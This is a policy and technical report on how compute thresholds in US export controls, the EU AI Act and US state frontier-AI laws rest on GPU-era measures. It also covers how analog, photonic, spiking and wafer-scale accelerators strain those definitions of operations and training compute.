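# GPU-era assumptions in the rules that govern AI computing power

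## The rules, the quantities they use and the machine they describe

AI computing power, usually shortened to compute, is the processing capacity that developers use to train and run artificial-intelligence models. The current rules on it date from October 2022, when the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that licenses exports of sensitive goods, restricted sales of advanced chips to China. The European Union and several American states have since passed laws on the models. Nearly all of these rules apply only above a threshold. A model is covered once its developer has used more than a set number of calculations to train it, and a chip needs an export licence once it can calculate faster than a set rate.

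When officials wrote the rules, AI developers were using data centres full of graphics processing units (GPUs), and the rules' units of measurement came from those machines. A GPU is a chip first designed for drawing images, but it also suits neural networks because it can do many small calculations at once. It is the most common kind of accelerator, a chip built to do the arithmetic of neural networks quickly. Engineers are also building computers that calculate with light, analog currents or brief electrical spikes, and it is not clear that the same units suit them.

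### Training a large model on GPUs

A neural network consists largely of numbers called weights, arranged in tables called matrices. A language model turns each piece of text (a token, usually a short word or part of a longer one) into a list of numbers, then multiplies that list by one matrix after another to predict the next token. To do the multiplication, the chip multiplies the first number in the list by the matching weight, adds the product to a running sum and moves on to the next number. Each step is a multiply-accumulate, which by convention counts as two operations. A matrix with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns holds about 67 million weights, so passing one token through it takes about 134 million operations. This count assumes a dense calculation, in which the chip processes every element. A sparse calculation skips elements that are zero or inactive.

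In training, the software compares the model's guess with the token that came next, works backwards through the same matrices to find how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts every weight slightly. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, so engineers estimate the total for a dense model at six operations per weight per token. A model with one trillion weights trained on 17 trillion tokens would therefore need 6 × 1 trillion × 17 trillion operations, or about 10^26 (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). This total is the model's training compute. It is the quantity used in the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), better known as Executive Order 14110, in the EU AI Act, and in the "frontier model" laws of California, New York and Illinois, which cover the largest and most advanced models.

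Training compute is a total number of operations, while export controls on chips use a rate, operations per second. That rate depends on the bit length of the numbers the chip processes, which is how many binary digits each number takes up, such as 16, 8 or 4. Shorter numbers are less precise, but the chip can process more of them per second. BIS therefore scores a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length. Nvidia rates its H100, a GPU on sale since 2022, at about 989 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of roughly 15,800. The H100 runs twice as fast at 8 bits, so its TPP stays the same. A second score, performance density, divides TPP by the area of the chip.

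Besides doing arithmetic, the processor has to fetch the weights from memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor and joined to it by a very wide connection. A trillion weights at two bytes each fill 2,000 gigabytes, so it takes 25 H100s just to hold them, and training needs several times that for the records the software keeps on each weight. The connection carries about 3.35 trillion bytes per second, and in the time it takes to deliver one 16-bit weight, the processor could do almost 600 operations. Unless the software uses each weight on hundreds of tokens before fetching the next, the processor has to wait for data. BIS brought certain HBM under control in its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), based on memory bandwidth relative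 to the area of the memory package.

A single H100 running at its rated peak would take about 3,200 years to perform 10^26 operations, so developers spread the work over tens of thousands of chips. Each chip, or group of chips, takes a different batch of text and calculates its own adjustments to the weights. The chips then exchange these adjustments over a network, average them and start the next step. If a model is too large for one chip, the chips must also pass intermediate results to one another mid-calculation. A slow link leaves thousands of chips idle. The cluster definition in the White House order closely follows this arrangement. It covers machines in a single data centre, joined by networking of over 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI. At 16 bits, that is about 100,000 H100s. If such a cluster ran at that maximum,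 it would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or just under twelve days.

The remaining quantities describe how factories make the chips. An H100 has about 80 billion transistors, the switches that do the calculating, on about 814 square millimetres of silicon. Manufacturers reach that density with a recent process node, the label for a generation of chip manufacturing (such as 16/14 nanometres or 5 nanometres), and with non-planar transistors, whose channel rises from the silicon surface. Both appear in the definition of an "advanced-node" chip that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) updated in December 2024. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2024), a logic chip meets the definition if it has non-planar transistors or comes from a node of 16/14 nanometres or less. Memory chips have separate tests, such as 128 or more layers for flash memory. BIS added transistor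 count a month later in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which covers foundries, the factories that make chips to other firms' designs, and the companies that package them. The rule presumes that advanced logic chips are restricted, and a low transistor count is one way to rebut that presumption.

BIS described the machine it had in mind in the preamble to its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The agency explained to exporters how training adjusts weights, stated that the most advanced models at the time required large clusters of advanced chips, and noted that leading developers had raised their computing power by many orders of magnitude in a decade. It concluded from "the structure of AI models and these industry trends" that controls on chips and on finished weights could work. This argument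 rests on an accurate description of what leading developers were doing in January 2025. It does not claim that a capable model could come only from such a cluster, and it would be much weaker if developers found another kind of machine to train on.

### What is in force at the end of 2026

President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, in an order that also revoked other Biden orders. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) confirms the rescission and describes Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, which instead directs agencies to identify "covered frontier models" by testing their cyber capabilities on a classified benchmark. Developers take part voluntarily.

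US state laws still use training compute as a threshold. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's Senate Bill 315 have been enacted and take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). All three laws set the threshold at 10^26 operations and add a revenue test, which limits the heavier duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The EU AI Act's threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25 floating-point operations (operations on numbers stored with an exponent). Above that threshold, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", which brings extra duties.

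The export controls have a more complicated history, mostly because of the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, known as the AI diffusion rule. It would have required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, and it added a control on the weights of the most advanced closed models. The rule formally took effect on 13 January 2025, with compliance due from 15 May. On 13 May, the Commerce Department announced that it planned to rescind and replace the rule, and BIS said that it would not enforce it. According to the law firm Pillsbury's summary of a decision by the Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of Congress, the promise not to enforce was itself a rule subject to congressional review, but the rescission was still only a plan and the diffusion rule remained in the Code of Federal Regulations. CNA's *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on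 AI chip exports* reports that a draft replacement went to other agencies in February 2026 and that the department withdrew it on 13 March.

The limbo left exporters asking whether the November 2023 licence requirement for certain chips still existed, because the diffusion rule had moved it to another section of the regulations. BIS answered that it did, according to Holland & Knight (2026). BIS settled the question only with the interim final rule it announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), where "super intelligence" is the administration's current term for AI. That rule took effect on 19 November 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster reports in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that it rescinds most of the diffusion rule, including the control on model weights, but keeps a licence exception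 for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of the controls over certain chips made abroad with American technology.

The November rule also introduced a threshold of 12 million aggregate TPP. Exporters now need a licence to send controlled chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it will provide more than this amount to companies headquartered in China, in other countries under a US arms embargo, or in Macau. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, equates the threshold to about 750 H100s, and dividing 12 million by the H100's TPP gives nearly the same figure. The threshold also covers the combined capacity of "linked data centers", which Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes as separate sites that work as one pooled resource. The 2023 order counted only machines in a single building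 complex, and its threshold was more than a hundred times higher.

| Instrument | Quantities it uses | Status at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | Training operations: 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Clusters: operations per second, network bandwidth, single site | Rescinded 20 January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Training operations: 10^25, floating-point | In force; duties for general-purpose models apply since August 2025 |
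| California, Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) | Training operations: 10^26, integer or floating-point; revenue | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | As in California | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, Senate Bill 315 (2026) | As in California | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| US chip controls, entries 3A090 and 4A090 (2022, revised 2023) | TPP, performance density | In force; since January 2026 case-by-case review for certain chips to China and Macau |
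| US memory control, entry 3A090.c (December 2024) | Memory bandwidth per unit of package area | In force |
| US manufacturing controls (2022, definition updated December 2024) | Process node, transistor shape; layers, cell area and density for memory | In force |
| US foundry due-diligence rule (January 2025) | Process node, transistor shape, transistor count | In force; ways to rebut the presumption narrowed in November 2026 |
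| US AI diffusion rule (January 2025) | TPP added up over many chips; training operations for model weights | Never enforced; mostly rescinded 19 November 2026 |
| US remote-access rule (November 2026) | Aggregate TPP in one data centre or several linked ones | In force since 19 November 2026 |

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial in licensing for China and Macau. It changed how officials judge an application but left the chip scores as they were.

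### Why a rescinded order still matters

Two of the eleven entries are defunct or nearly so, but they belong in the audit because drafters reuse each other's language. Executive Order 14110 applied to any model trained with "computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". The Illinois General Assembly's published text of the bill, in the version sent from one chamber to the other, uses the same phrase to define a frontier model. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the same number and operation types for the law as enacted.

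New York's borrowing from California is documented. The RAISE Act originally counted "computational operations" and had a second test, training costs above $100 million. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), legislators later replaced this with California's description of the models covered. The law firm Davis Polk calls the two thresholds identical, including in how they count compute used for later fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). California's borrowing from the federal order is inferred from wording and dates, but the inference seems safe because both texts use the unusual phrase "integer or floating-point operations" with the same exponent.

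So any defect in that phrase is now a defect in three state laws. The order also defines "integer operation" and "floating-point operation", and a court or developer unsure about the state wording may well consult it. Even lawyers' summaries are imprecise on this point. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes all three state thresholds in floating-point operations alone, which would leave out training done with integer operations.

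### Three ways for a technical rule to fail

Suppose a country taxes cars by engine displacement, the volume the pistons sweep inside the cylinders. Parliament chose displacement because it was printed in every car's papers and because cars with big engines were generally powerful and used a lot of fuel. An electric car has no cylinders, so it has no displacement to tax.

The scope test is whether the legal wording covers the machine at all. For example, a tax on "motor vehicles" covers an electric car, but a tax on "vehicles with an internal combustion engine" does not, however powerful the car is.

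If the statute does cover an electric car, the tax office needs a displacement figure for a car with no cylinders. One official might enter zero. Another might convert the motor's kilowatts into litres by comparing it with a typical petrol engine, but the tax bill would then depend on which engine the official picked. The rule fails the measurement test because nobody can calculate the regulated quantity for this machine without making arbitrary choices.

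Parliament could settle the matter by decreeing that electric cars count as zero litres. Every official would then reach the same answer, but a two-tonne electric car that is faster than most petrol cars would be taxed less than a small hatchback. The tax would fail the proxy test, which is whether the quantity still indicates what the rule is meant to address. For rules on computing power, that is AI capability. A proxy can also err in the other direction, leading to a heavy charge on a machine that poses little of the risk in question.

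A rule can pass one of these tests and fail another, and the remedies differ. A rule that fails on scope needs new wording, while one that fails on measurement needs an agreed procedure for counting. The White House order allowed for its proxy becoming outdated by telling the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions for models and clusters and update them regularly, with 10^26 and 10^20 as interim thresholds. Raising or lowering a threshold can help when chips or training methods improve, but not when nobody knows how to count a machine's operations.

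## Computers that do not work like a GPU, and what they have been shown to do

Whether anyone can count a machine's operations depends on how the machine applies a weight to an input. In an H100, a digital circuit performs a multiply-accumulate. Other machines pass a current through a memory cell, dim a beam of light or send a message between artificial neurons. Some of these machines are on sale, while others exist only as laboratory prototypes.

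*Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) and Trends* (Reuther, Michaleas and colleagues, 2025) lists more than 100 commercial accelerators announced by the summer of 2025. Only five are analog, from the American companies Mythic, Aspinity and AIStorm, and the list has no category for photonic or spiking chips. The survey leaves out research chips, so it does not show everything engineers can build.

### Digital chips that keep the weights close

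The digital alternatives are the most similar to a GPU. *Design and Optimization of Efficient Digital Machine Learning Accelerators* (Tang, Cho and colleagues, 2025) describes a common design called the systolic array, a grid of small calculating units, each wired to its neighbours. The chip first loads one weight into each unit. The first input then enters the top row from the left, and the unit there multiplies it by its weight and passes the product down. One clock tick later, the second input enters the second row, where a unit multiplies it by another weight and adds the product to the sum arriving from above. Inputs keep moving right and sums keep moving down until the totals come out at the bottom. Each step is still an ordinary multiply-accumulate on numbers with a known bit length, but most of the data travels only as far as the next unit.

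A designer can go further and store the weights permanently on the chip, beside the circuits that use them, so that the processor doesn't have to wait for HBM. One version is digital in-memory computing, in which digital circuits do the arithmetic inside the memory array. Tang and colleagues name d-Matrix among the companies starting to sell it. But on-chip memory takes up a lot of silicon, so a large model needs many chips.

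Wafer-scale processors deal with the lack of space by using a much bigger chip. Factories normally cut a silicon wafer into dozens of chips. Cerebras, the American company behind the design, instead makes nearly the whole wafer into one processor. Its many small cores pass results to each other across the silicon, and each core multiplies and adds digitally, much as a GPU core does.

These machines use familiar number formats. Reuther and colleagues found that most accelerators run models best with 8-bit integers or 16-bit floating-point numbers. They also report that Cerebras's latest system, the CS-3, performs well in training, both alone and networked with others. The CS-3 is therefore the most important machine here for rules on training. IBM's NorthPole only runs models and does not train them. It grew out of the company's research on brain-like chips, but its 256 cores do conventional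 digital arithmetic on 8-, 4- or 2-bit numbers.

If a rule mishandles one of these digital designs, exporters and developers could run into the problem today. Problems that arise only with the remaining machines are less urgent, and how much less depends on whether the rule concerns running models or training them.

### Spiking chips

Spiking chips imitate nerve cells, which fire only occasionally. On Intel's Loihi 2, each artificial neuron is a small program running on one of the chip's 120 cores, and each core stores the weights and current values of its own neurons. When a neuron's output is not zero, its core sends a message to the connected neurons, which add the weighted value to their running totals. When the output is zero, the core sends nothing and the chip skips the work that would have followed. The arithmetic is digital and uses fixed-point numbers, which are integers with an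 agreed position for the binary point.

Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, adapted a language model with 370 million weights to this chip. The model's designers had avoided matrix multiplication by restricting every weight in a matrix to minus one, zero or plus one, times a scaling factor that the whole matrix shares. The chip therefore applies each weight by subtracting the input, skipping it or adding it. About 35% of the weights are zero. Elsewhere, the model still multiplies pairs of lists number by number, which involves no matrix.

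The team estimates that a 32-chip system generates 41.5 tokens per second at 405 millijoules per token. In its comparison, conventional language models of similar size on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia GPU module for devices such as robots, produced 13 to 15 tokens per second at roughly 720 to 1,200 millijoules per token. The Loihi 2 figures are preliminary, and the model is weak, averaging 39.6% on six language tests, against 51.1% for a 500-million-weight model from the Chinese developer Qwen.

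The same paper also compares Loihi 2 with an H100 running the same model. The H100 did far worse than Loihi 2 when writing a single text one token at a time, which leaves most of the GPU's arithmetic units idle. It managed about 13 tokens per second and used around 10,000 millijoules per token. The H100 did better than Loihi 2 when reading a 16,000-token prompt, because the machines could process many of the prompt's tokens together. It handled 84,600 tokens per second at 0.9 millijoules each, while Loihi 2 handled 6,632 at 3.7 millijoules. Training also processes many tokens together, so the prompt-reading figures are a better guide to how the two would compare there.

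Other papers are more optimistic. *Spike-driven Large Language Model* (2026) cites earlier work reporting energy savings of up to ten times and four times the throughput on several Loihi 2 chips, again compared with small GPUs. *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026) describes how silent neurons save work in two ways, since a core skips the arithmetic for zeros and the links between chips don't carry them. However, the model deployed on hardware was the dense version, and the paper calculates the savings with a performance model.

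### Analog chips that calculate inside memory

Analog in-memory computing does part of the calculation with physical quantities instead of digits. Each weight is the conductance of a memory cell (how easily current flows through it), and each input is a voltage. The current through the cell equals the voltage times the conductance, so the cell multiplies the two numbers. If many cells share a wire, their currents add up on it.

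*3D-NAND-CIM* (Narayanan, Vasilopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes a chip of this kind from IBM and Micron. The researchers bonded a 14 nm logic chip onto a wafer of 3D NAND flash, the type of memory used in phones and solid-state drives. To load a network, they erase a block of cells and then set the cells one by one, each to one of 16 conductance levels. Each weight uses four cells so that the chip can handle negative numbers.

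To multiply, the logic chip turns each 8-bit input into a series of voltage pulses on a row wire, and gives the pulses for more significant bits more influence on the result. Current flows through the cells into the column wires. At the end of each column, an analog-to-digital converter lets the current fill a tiny capacitor, empties it, and repeats, counting the cycles to get the digital result.

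One such multiplication takes 360 nanoseconds. The paper gives a peak speed of 2.92 trillion operations per second. This figure follows if the chip's four arrays, each with 512 by 256 weights, all work at once and every weight counts as one multiply-accumulate. Half of those operations are additions that no circuit carries out separately, because the currents merge on the wire. The weights have no exact bit length, but the researchers measured an error comparable to that of digital weights with between 3 and 4 bits.

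The chip was tested on a network of 11 million weights that sorts small photographs into ten categories. The network classified 95.96% of them correctly using the chip and 96.39% in software. With 100 categories, the gap was wider, with 76.57% correct using the chip and 79.8% in software. The chip did the matrix multiplications and a conventional computer did everything else.

The chip performed 4.2 trillion operations per second for each watt of power. An H100 performs about 2.8 trillion at its rated 8-bit speed and full 700 watts, which also power its memory and the rest of the board, so the analog chip's lead is small at best. Its main advance is density, with 4.8 million weights per square millimetre, at least ten times as many as any earlier chip in the paper's comparison. A trillion weights would still need about 200,000 square millimetres, the area of roughly 250 H100 processors. The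 earlier chips that use non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents without power, were made with 14, 40 and 65 nm processes, and the largest held 76 million weights.

The best evidence on language models comes from *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (2026). It considers two types of analog memory one day after programming, when the stored values have begun to drift. The accuracy of most unmodified language models fell almost to that of random guessing. With the paper's correction method, two models of 8 and 14 billion weights came within 4 percentage points of their normal accuracy using 6- and 8-bit converters, while smaller models lost more. The results presumably come from simulated memory, since these models are about a hundred times larger than any analog chip in the IBM and Micron comparison could hold.

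### Processors that calculate with light

The analog optical computer that Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues (2025) built at Microsoft uses light to multiply inputs by weights. Sixteen tiny LEDs represent the inputs by their brightness. Light from each LED spreads across a row of pixels, and each pixel lets through a share of the light set by one weight. A light detector below each column adds up the products by collecting the light that reaches it. A second set of pixels handles negative weights. Analog electronics then apply the other steps of the network and feed the result back to the LEDs.

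*Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization* describes a machine in which a signal circulates, at about 20 nanoseconds per round, until it settles on an answer. No clock divides the process into steps. Settling takes about nine rounds, or 180 nanoseconds, but the researchers then sample the result for 6,400 nanoseconds to average out noise. The hardware holds 256 weights at 9-bit precision, or 4,096 if it runs sixteen small networks in turn. With 256 weights, its classifications of simple images (handwritten digits and items of clothing) matched those of a software simulation of the hardware 99.8% of the time. The paper projects that a larger future machine would perform about 500 trillion operations per second per watt, more than 100 times the efficiency of leading GPUs.

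The largest photonic processors come from companies. Liu, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Recent breakthroughs in large-scale integrated photonic computing*, compare PACE, from Lightelligence, with Envise, from the American company Lightmatter. PACE uses a 28 nm control chip and multiplies a list of 64 numbers by a 64 by 64 matrix in 3 nanoseconds, with an average accuracy equivalent to 7.61 bits. Liu and colleagues, some of whom built PACE, report that it solved certain optimisation problems about a hundred times faster than commercial GPUs. Results on such problems are weak evidence of how PACE would perform on a language model.

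Envise is closer to an AI accelerator. It has four photonic cores, each handling a 128 by 128 matrix, with 12 nm electronics to control them. Because the cores hold only about 65,000 weights at a time, the electronics have to feed in a larger network block by block. According to Physics World, one core measures 14 by 24.96 millimetres, over 40% of the area of an H100 processor.

Envise uses a number format that Lightmatter calls adaptive block floating-point. According to the company's *A New Kind of Computer*, the electronics divide the inputs and weights into blocks and give each block a single exponent, based on its largest value. The photonic part computes with the scaled numbers, and the electronics then reapply the exponents. On a GPU, each floating-point number has its own exponent, so it's debatable whether the photonic part performs floating-point operations.

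Envise, Lightmatter's photonic processor, reached 97.8% of the accuracy of 32-bit digital arithmetic on ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, without retraining. Lightmatter reports that Envise also ran BERT, a language model from 2018, and a program that plays Atari games. Envise performs 65.5 trillion operations per second on about 80 watts, or roughly 0.8 trillion per watt. An H100's rated specifications work out to about 1.4 trillion per watt at 16 bits, so Envise has not yet demonstrated the energy advantage that its supporters expect from light. Lightmatter's business has since moved to using light to connect chips, to which the company is now "fully committed", according to a foreword to its own account.

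Other recent prototypes are far smaller. *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor* (Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2026) describes a processor that fits into a standard server rack and accepts instructions from PyTorch, a common AI programming library, but has only nine inputs and three outputs. *Beyond Silicon* (2026), a review of the field, describes a more extreme device made of several 3D-printed layers that bend light from an image of a handwritten digit to a spot corresponding to the right number. Its weights could not change after the layers were printed, and it did essentially no active computation.

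### Training on these machines

| Machine | Where the weights sit | Largest network it ran | Trained on the machine? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash-memory chip (Narayanan and colleagues) | Conductance of memory cells | 11 million weights | No |
| Analog optical computer (Kalinin and colleagues) | Pixels that dim light | 4,096 weights | No |
| Envise (Liu and colleagues) | Electronic memory, fed into photonic cores in blocks | Networks such as ResNet-18 and BERT | No |
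| Loihi 2 (Abreu and colleagues) | Digital memory in each core | 370 million weights | No |
| Nokia Bell Labs photonic chip | Devices that dim light according to a current | 24 weights | Yes |

Training has a forward pass and a backward pass, and the backward pass is harder to do with light because it also needs the slope of each neuron's response. *Integrated photonic deep neural network with end-to-end on-chip backpropagation training* (Ashtiani, Idjadi and Kim, 2025) reports that Nokia's analog hardware performed both passes on one silicon chip, while a microcontroller stored the data and calculated the final error.

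Their network has two inputs, eight neurons in the middle and one output. Its hardest task was to sort points in a square into two classes. After 40 rounds of training on 50 of the 200 points, its best accuracy was 92.5%. When the researchers instead trained the network on a digital computer and copied the weights to the chip, accuracy varied widely between attempts, because no two optical devices on the chip are quite the same. Training on the chip compensated for these differences. Even so, Ashtiani and colleagues describe a large general-purpose photonic processor that could compete with GPUs as "a distant goal".

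A language model with a trillion weights is about 40 billion times larger, and noise is one reason engineers can't simply scale up the approach. The typical error in the flash-memory chip is 4.1% of the largest output. That does little harm when the network only has to choose the most likely of ten categories, but a training step changes each weight by a tiny amount, and errors of that size can overwhelm it. Averaging over many examples removes some random noise, but it doesn't help if a cell is consistently off or its value drifts. More precision also takes more energy. According to Lightmatter, the energy needed for photonic computing rises at least exponentially with the precision required.

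Flash memory suits a model that stays the same for months, because the chip can hold the weights without power and never has to fetch them. But training changes the weights constantly. A developer training on 17 trillion tokens in batches of ten million would change every weight 1.7 million times. On the IBM and Micron chip, each change would mean erasing a block and setting its cells again one by one, and with 16 levels per cell, most adjustments would be too small to register. Liu and colleagues list slow switching and limited endurance as problems for photonic devices that store weights in phase-change materials. By contrast, the core in *120 GOPS Photonic tensor core in thin-film lithium niobate* can update its weights 60 billion times a second, and its developers trained it to classify small images. However, it has only two light modulators and computes a whole network layer with them.

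Converting between analog and digital signals uses up much of what analog arithmetic saves. In one memory chip examined in *Comprehending In-memory Computing Trends via Proper Benchmarking* (Shanbhag and Roy, 2022), the converters and other supporting circuits took up 90% of the memory bank's area. The paper also found that the energy advantage of the best analog designs over digital ones fell from 17 times for a single bank to about 3 times for complete processors. Most photonic networks also have to convert signals, turning light into electricity and back between layers, and *Photonic convolutional neural network with pre-trained in situ training* (2026) concludes that this cancels much of the gain in speed and energy. Training usually adds more conversions, because the backward pass needs intermediate results saved during the forward pass.

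Software is also an obstacle, though a less fundamental one. Liu and colleagues point out that today's programs, number formats and training methods assume digital hardware. PyTorch can already run finished models on some photonic processors. Training is harder because the software has to allow for noise and differences between individual chips. Even running a model on Loihi 2 required special low-level code, and the team had to redesign some calculations to suit the chip.

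Analog hardware could therefore matter for rules on running models well before it matters for rules on training. Analog chips for running small networks are already on the market, and a much denser successor to the IBM and Micron prototype might hold a useful language model. If analog training arrives, it will probably combine analog and digital hardware at first. Ashtiani and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which a photonic chip multiplied by the weights of one layer while a digital computer handled the rest of the training. A developer using such a system would have a count of digital operations for only part of the training.

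## What counts as an operation in training-compute thresholds

A developer who trains a model partly on analog hardware has to decide which of the machine's calculations to report, and the answer depends on what the law counts as an operation.

### The legal wording

The White House order set its main threshold at 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations" and defined both terms. A floating-point operation is "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". The order defines these as numbers that computers typically represent by "an integer of fixed precision scaled by an integer exponent of a fixed base". For example, a computer can store 6.5 as 13 × 2^-1, where 13 is the integer, 2 is the base and -1 is the exponent. An integer operation is one "involving only integers", or whole numbers.

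The EU AI Act counts only floating-point operations. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, quotes the test in Article 51(2), which is that the cumulative amount of computation used for training, "measured in floating point operations", must exceed 10^25. Article 3(67) defines a floating-point operation in the same terms as the White House order, but the Act does not define an integer operation.

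California's act sets the same threshold as the White House order for "a quantity of computing power", but defines neither kind of operation. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training that rewards the model for good answers) or other material modification. New York and Illinois follow California, though New York dropped an earlier phrase, "computational operations", that would have suited more kinds of machine.

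The word "assignment" in the federal and EU definitions makes the operation count ambiguous even on a GPU. In programming, an assignment stores a value under a name. A multiply-accumulate multiplies, adds and stores the new sum, so a literal reader could count three operations where engineers count two. A training run of 7 × 10^25 operations by the usual count would come to 1.05 × 10^26, over the limit in the White House order. The Commission's own methods use the engineers' count, so the ambiguity probably matters only to a developer just below a threshold.

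### Integers, spikes, light and currents

Lawyers could read these phrases narrowly or broadly. On the narrow reading, "floating-point operations" means a specific kind of arithmetic, and only that kind counts toward the total. On the broad reading, the term is only a unit of measurement, like horsepower for engines. The table shows what the narrow reading would cover.

| How the machine calculates during training | US wording (integer or floating-point) | EU wording (floating-point) |
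|---|---|---|
| 16-bit floating-point numbers on a GPU | Yes | Yes |
| 8-bit integers on a digital accelerator | Yes | No |
| Fixed-point numbers on a spiking chip such as Loihi 2 | Probably | Doubtful |
| Blocks of numbers with a shared exponent, on a photonic chip such as Envise | Probably | Probably |
| Voltages and conductances in memory cells | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Light of varying brightness, as in Microsoft's analog optical computer | Doubtful | Doubtful |

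The two wordings differ most clearly on integers. A developer who trained a model entirely in 8-bit integers could argue that its EU total was zero, even if it was trained on ordinary GPUs. This difference isn't urgent, because Erben and colleagues describe 16-bit floating-point numbers as the industry standard for training and 8-bit floating-point numbers as promising.

Loihi 2, Intel's spiking chip, uses fixed-point numbers. It can store 6.5 as the integer 13 if its programmers have agreed that the last binary digit stands for halves. The circuits add and subtract whole numbers, so the American definition of an integer operation fits if a court looks at what the chip stores, but not if the court looks at the value, which is not whole. An EU regulator could argue that the number counts as floating-point because 13 × 2^-1 is an integer scaled by an exponent, and nothing in the EU definition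 requires the exponent to vary. However, engineers use "fixed-point" to mean the opposite of "floating-point".

The same definition helps classify operations on Envise, Lightmatter's photonic processor, in which each block of numbers shares one exponent. Each number in the block is still an integer scaled by an exponent of a fixed base, and the definition doesn't require each number to have its own exponent. The operation as a whole therefore arguably involves floating-point numbers, even though the light carries only the scaled values.

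The wording fits analog memory much less well. In the IBM and Micron flash chip, the inputs and outputs are digital, but a cell's conductance does the multiplying. That conductance can take any value near its target, so the multiplication doesn't involve "only integers". The cell doesn't hold an exponent either. On the narrow reading, the law would count the digital work before and after the multiplication but not the multiplication itself.

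The broad reading seems more likely to prevail. Article 51(2) refers to an amount of computation "measured in" floating-point operations, and California's act refers to "a quantity of computing power". In both phrases, operations are a unit of measurement. The narrow reading would also let a developer avoid duties by changing number format, even though the finished model might pose the same risks. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, argues that the EU threshold departs from technological neutrality, the principle that a law should not depend on a particular technical design. The broad reading would reduce that problem by covering every machine in the table, but regulators would then need a way to convert currents and light into operations.

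### What goes into the EU count

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the most detailed official counting method. The Commission bases its enforcement of the AI Act on them, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models. However, the guidelines don't bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

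The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 operations and it can generate text or speech, or create images or video from text. For this threshold, providers count only the computation that contributes directly to updating the weights. For the 10^25 threshold, they should add up all the computation that contributed to the model's capabilities.

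| Computation | In the cumulative total? |
|---|---|
| Training and fine-tuning that change the model's weights | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data (training material written by another model or the same one) | Yes |
| Training other models whose weights the provider merged into this one | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is open to the public | No |
| Evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) | No |
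| Experiments that only taught the researchers something | No |
| Training a larger "parent" model from which this one learned | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers | No |
| Repeating a calculation to avoid storing its result | No |

Computation used to generate synthetic data counts even if the developer discards the data. If a model generates 100 samples and the developer keeps the best ten, the computation for all 100 counts, because the developer needed all of them to find those ten. Erben and colleagues recommended excluding the generation of reusable synthetic data, since any developer could train on it later and an auditor might not recognise it. They acknowledged that recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, includes synthetic data generation in the count. The Commission followed the recital, except for public data.

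Even when every operation runs on a GPU, some of these counting conventions can change the total by a factor of ten. If a developer trains ten models with 10^25 operations each and combines them into one, Erben and colleagues would count only the largest contributor, giving 10^25. Under the Commission's rule on merged weights, the total would be 10^26.

Analog machines would raise further questions about what to count, because engineers might set a memory cell several times before it reaches the right conductance, or measure the same result hundreds of times to average out noise. The guidelines do not settle whether the repeated measurements count. A provider could argue that they resemble calculations repeated to save memory, which the Commission leaves out. The Commission could reply that without averaging, the model would not have learned as much.

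### The hardware formula

Once providers know what to count, they can choose how. One method in the annex is "tracking graphics processing unit ('GPU') usage", which the Commission calls the hardware-based approach. The formula is C = N × L × H × U, where:

- C is the training compute, in floating-point operations.
- N is the number of "GPUs or other hardware units".
- L is how long they run, in seconds.
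- H is the peak theoretical speed of each unit, in floating-point operations per second.
- U is the average utilisation, or the share of that peak that the units actually achieve.

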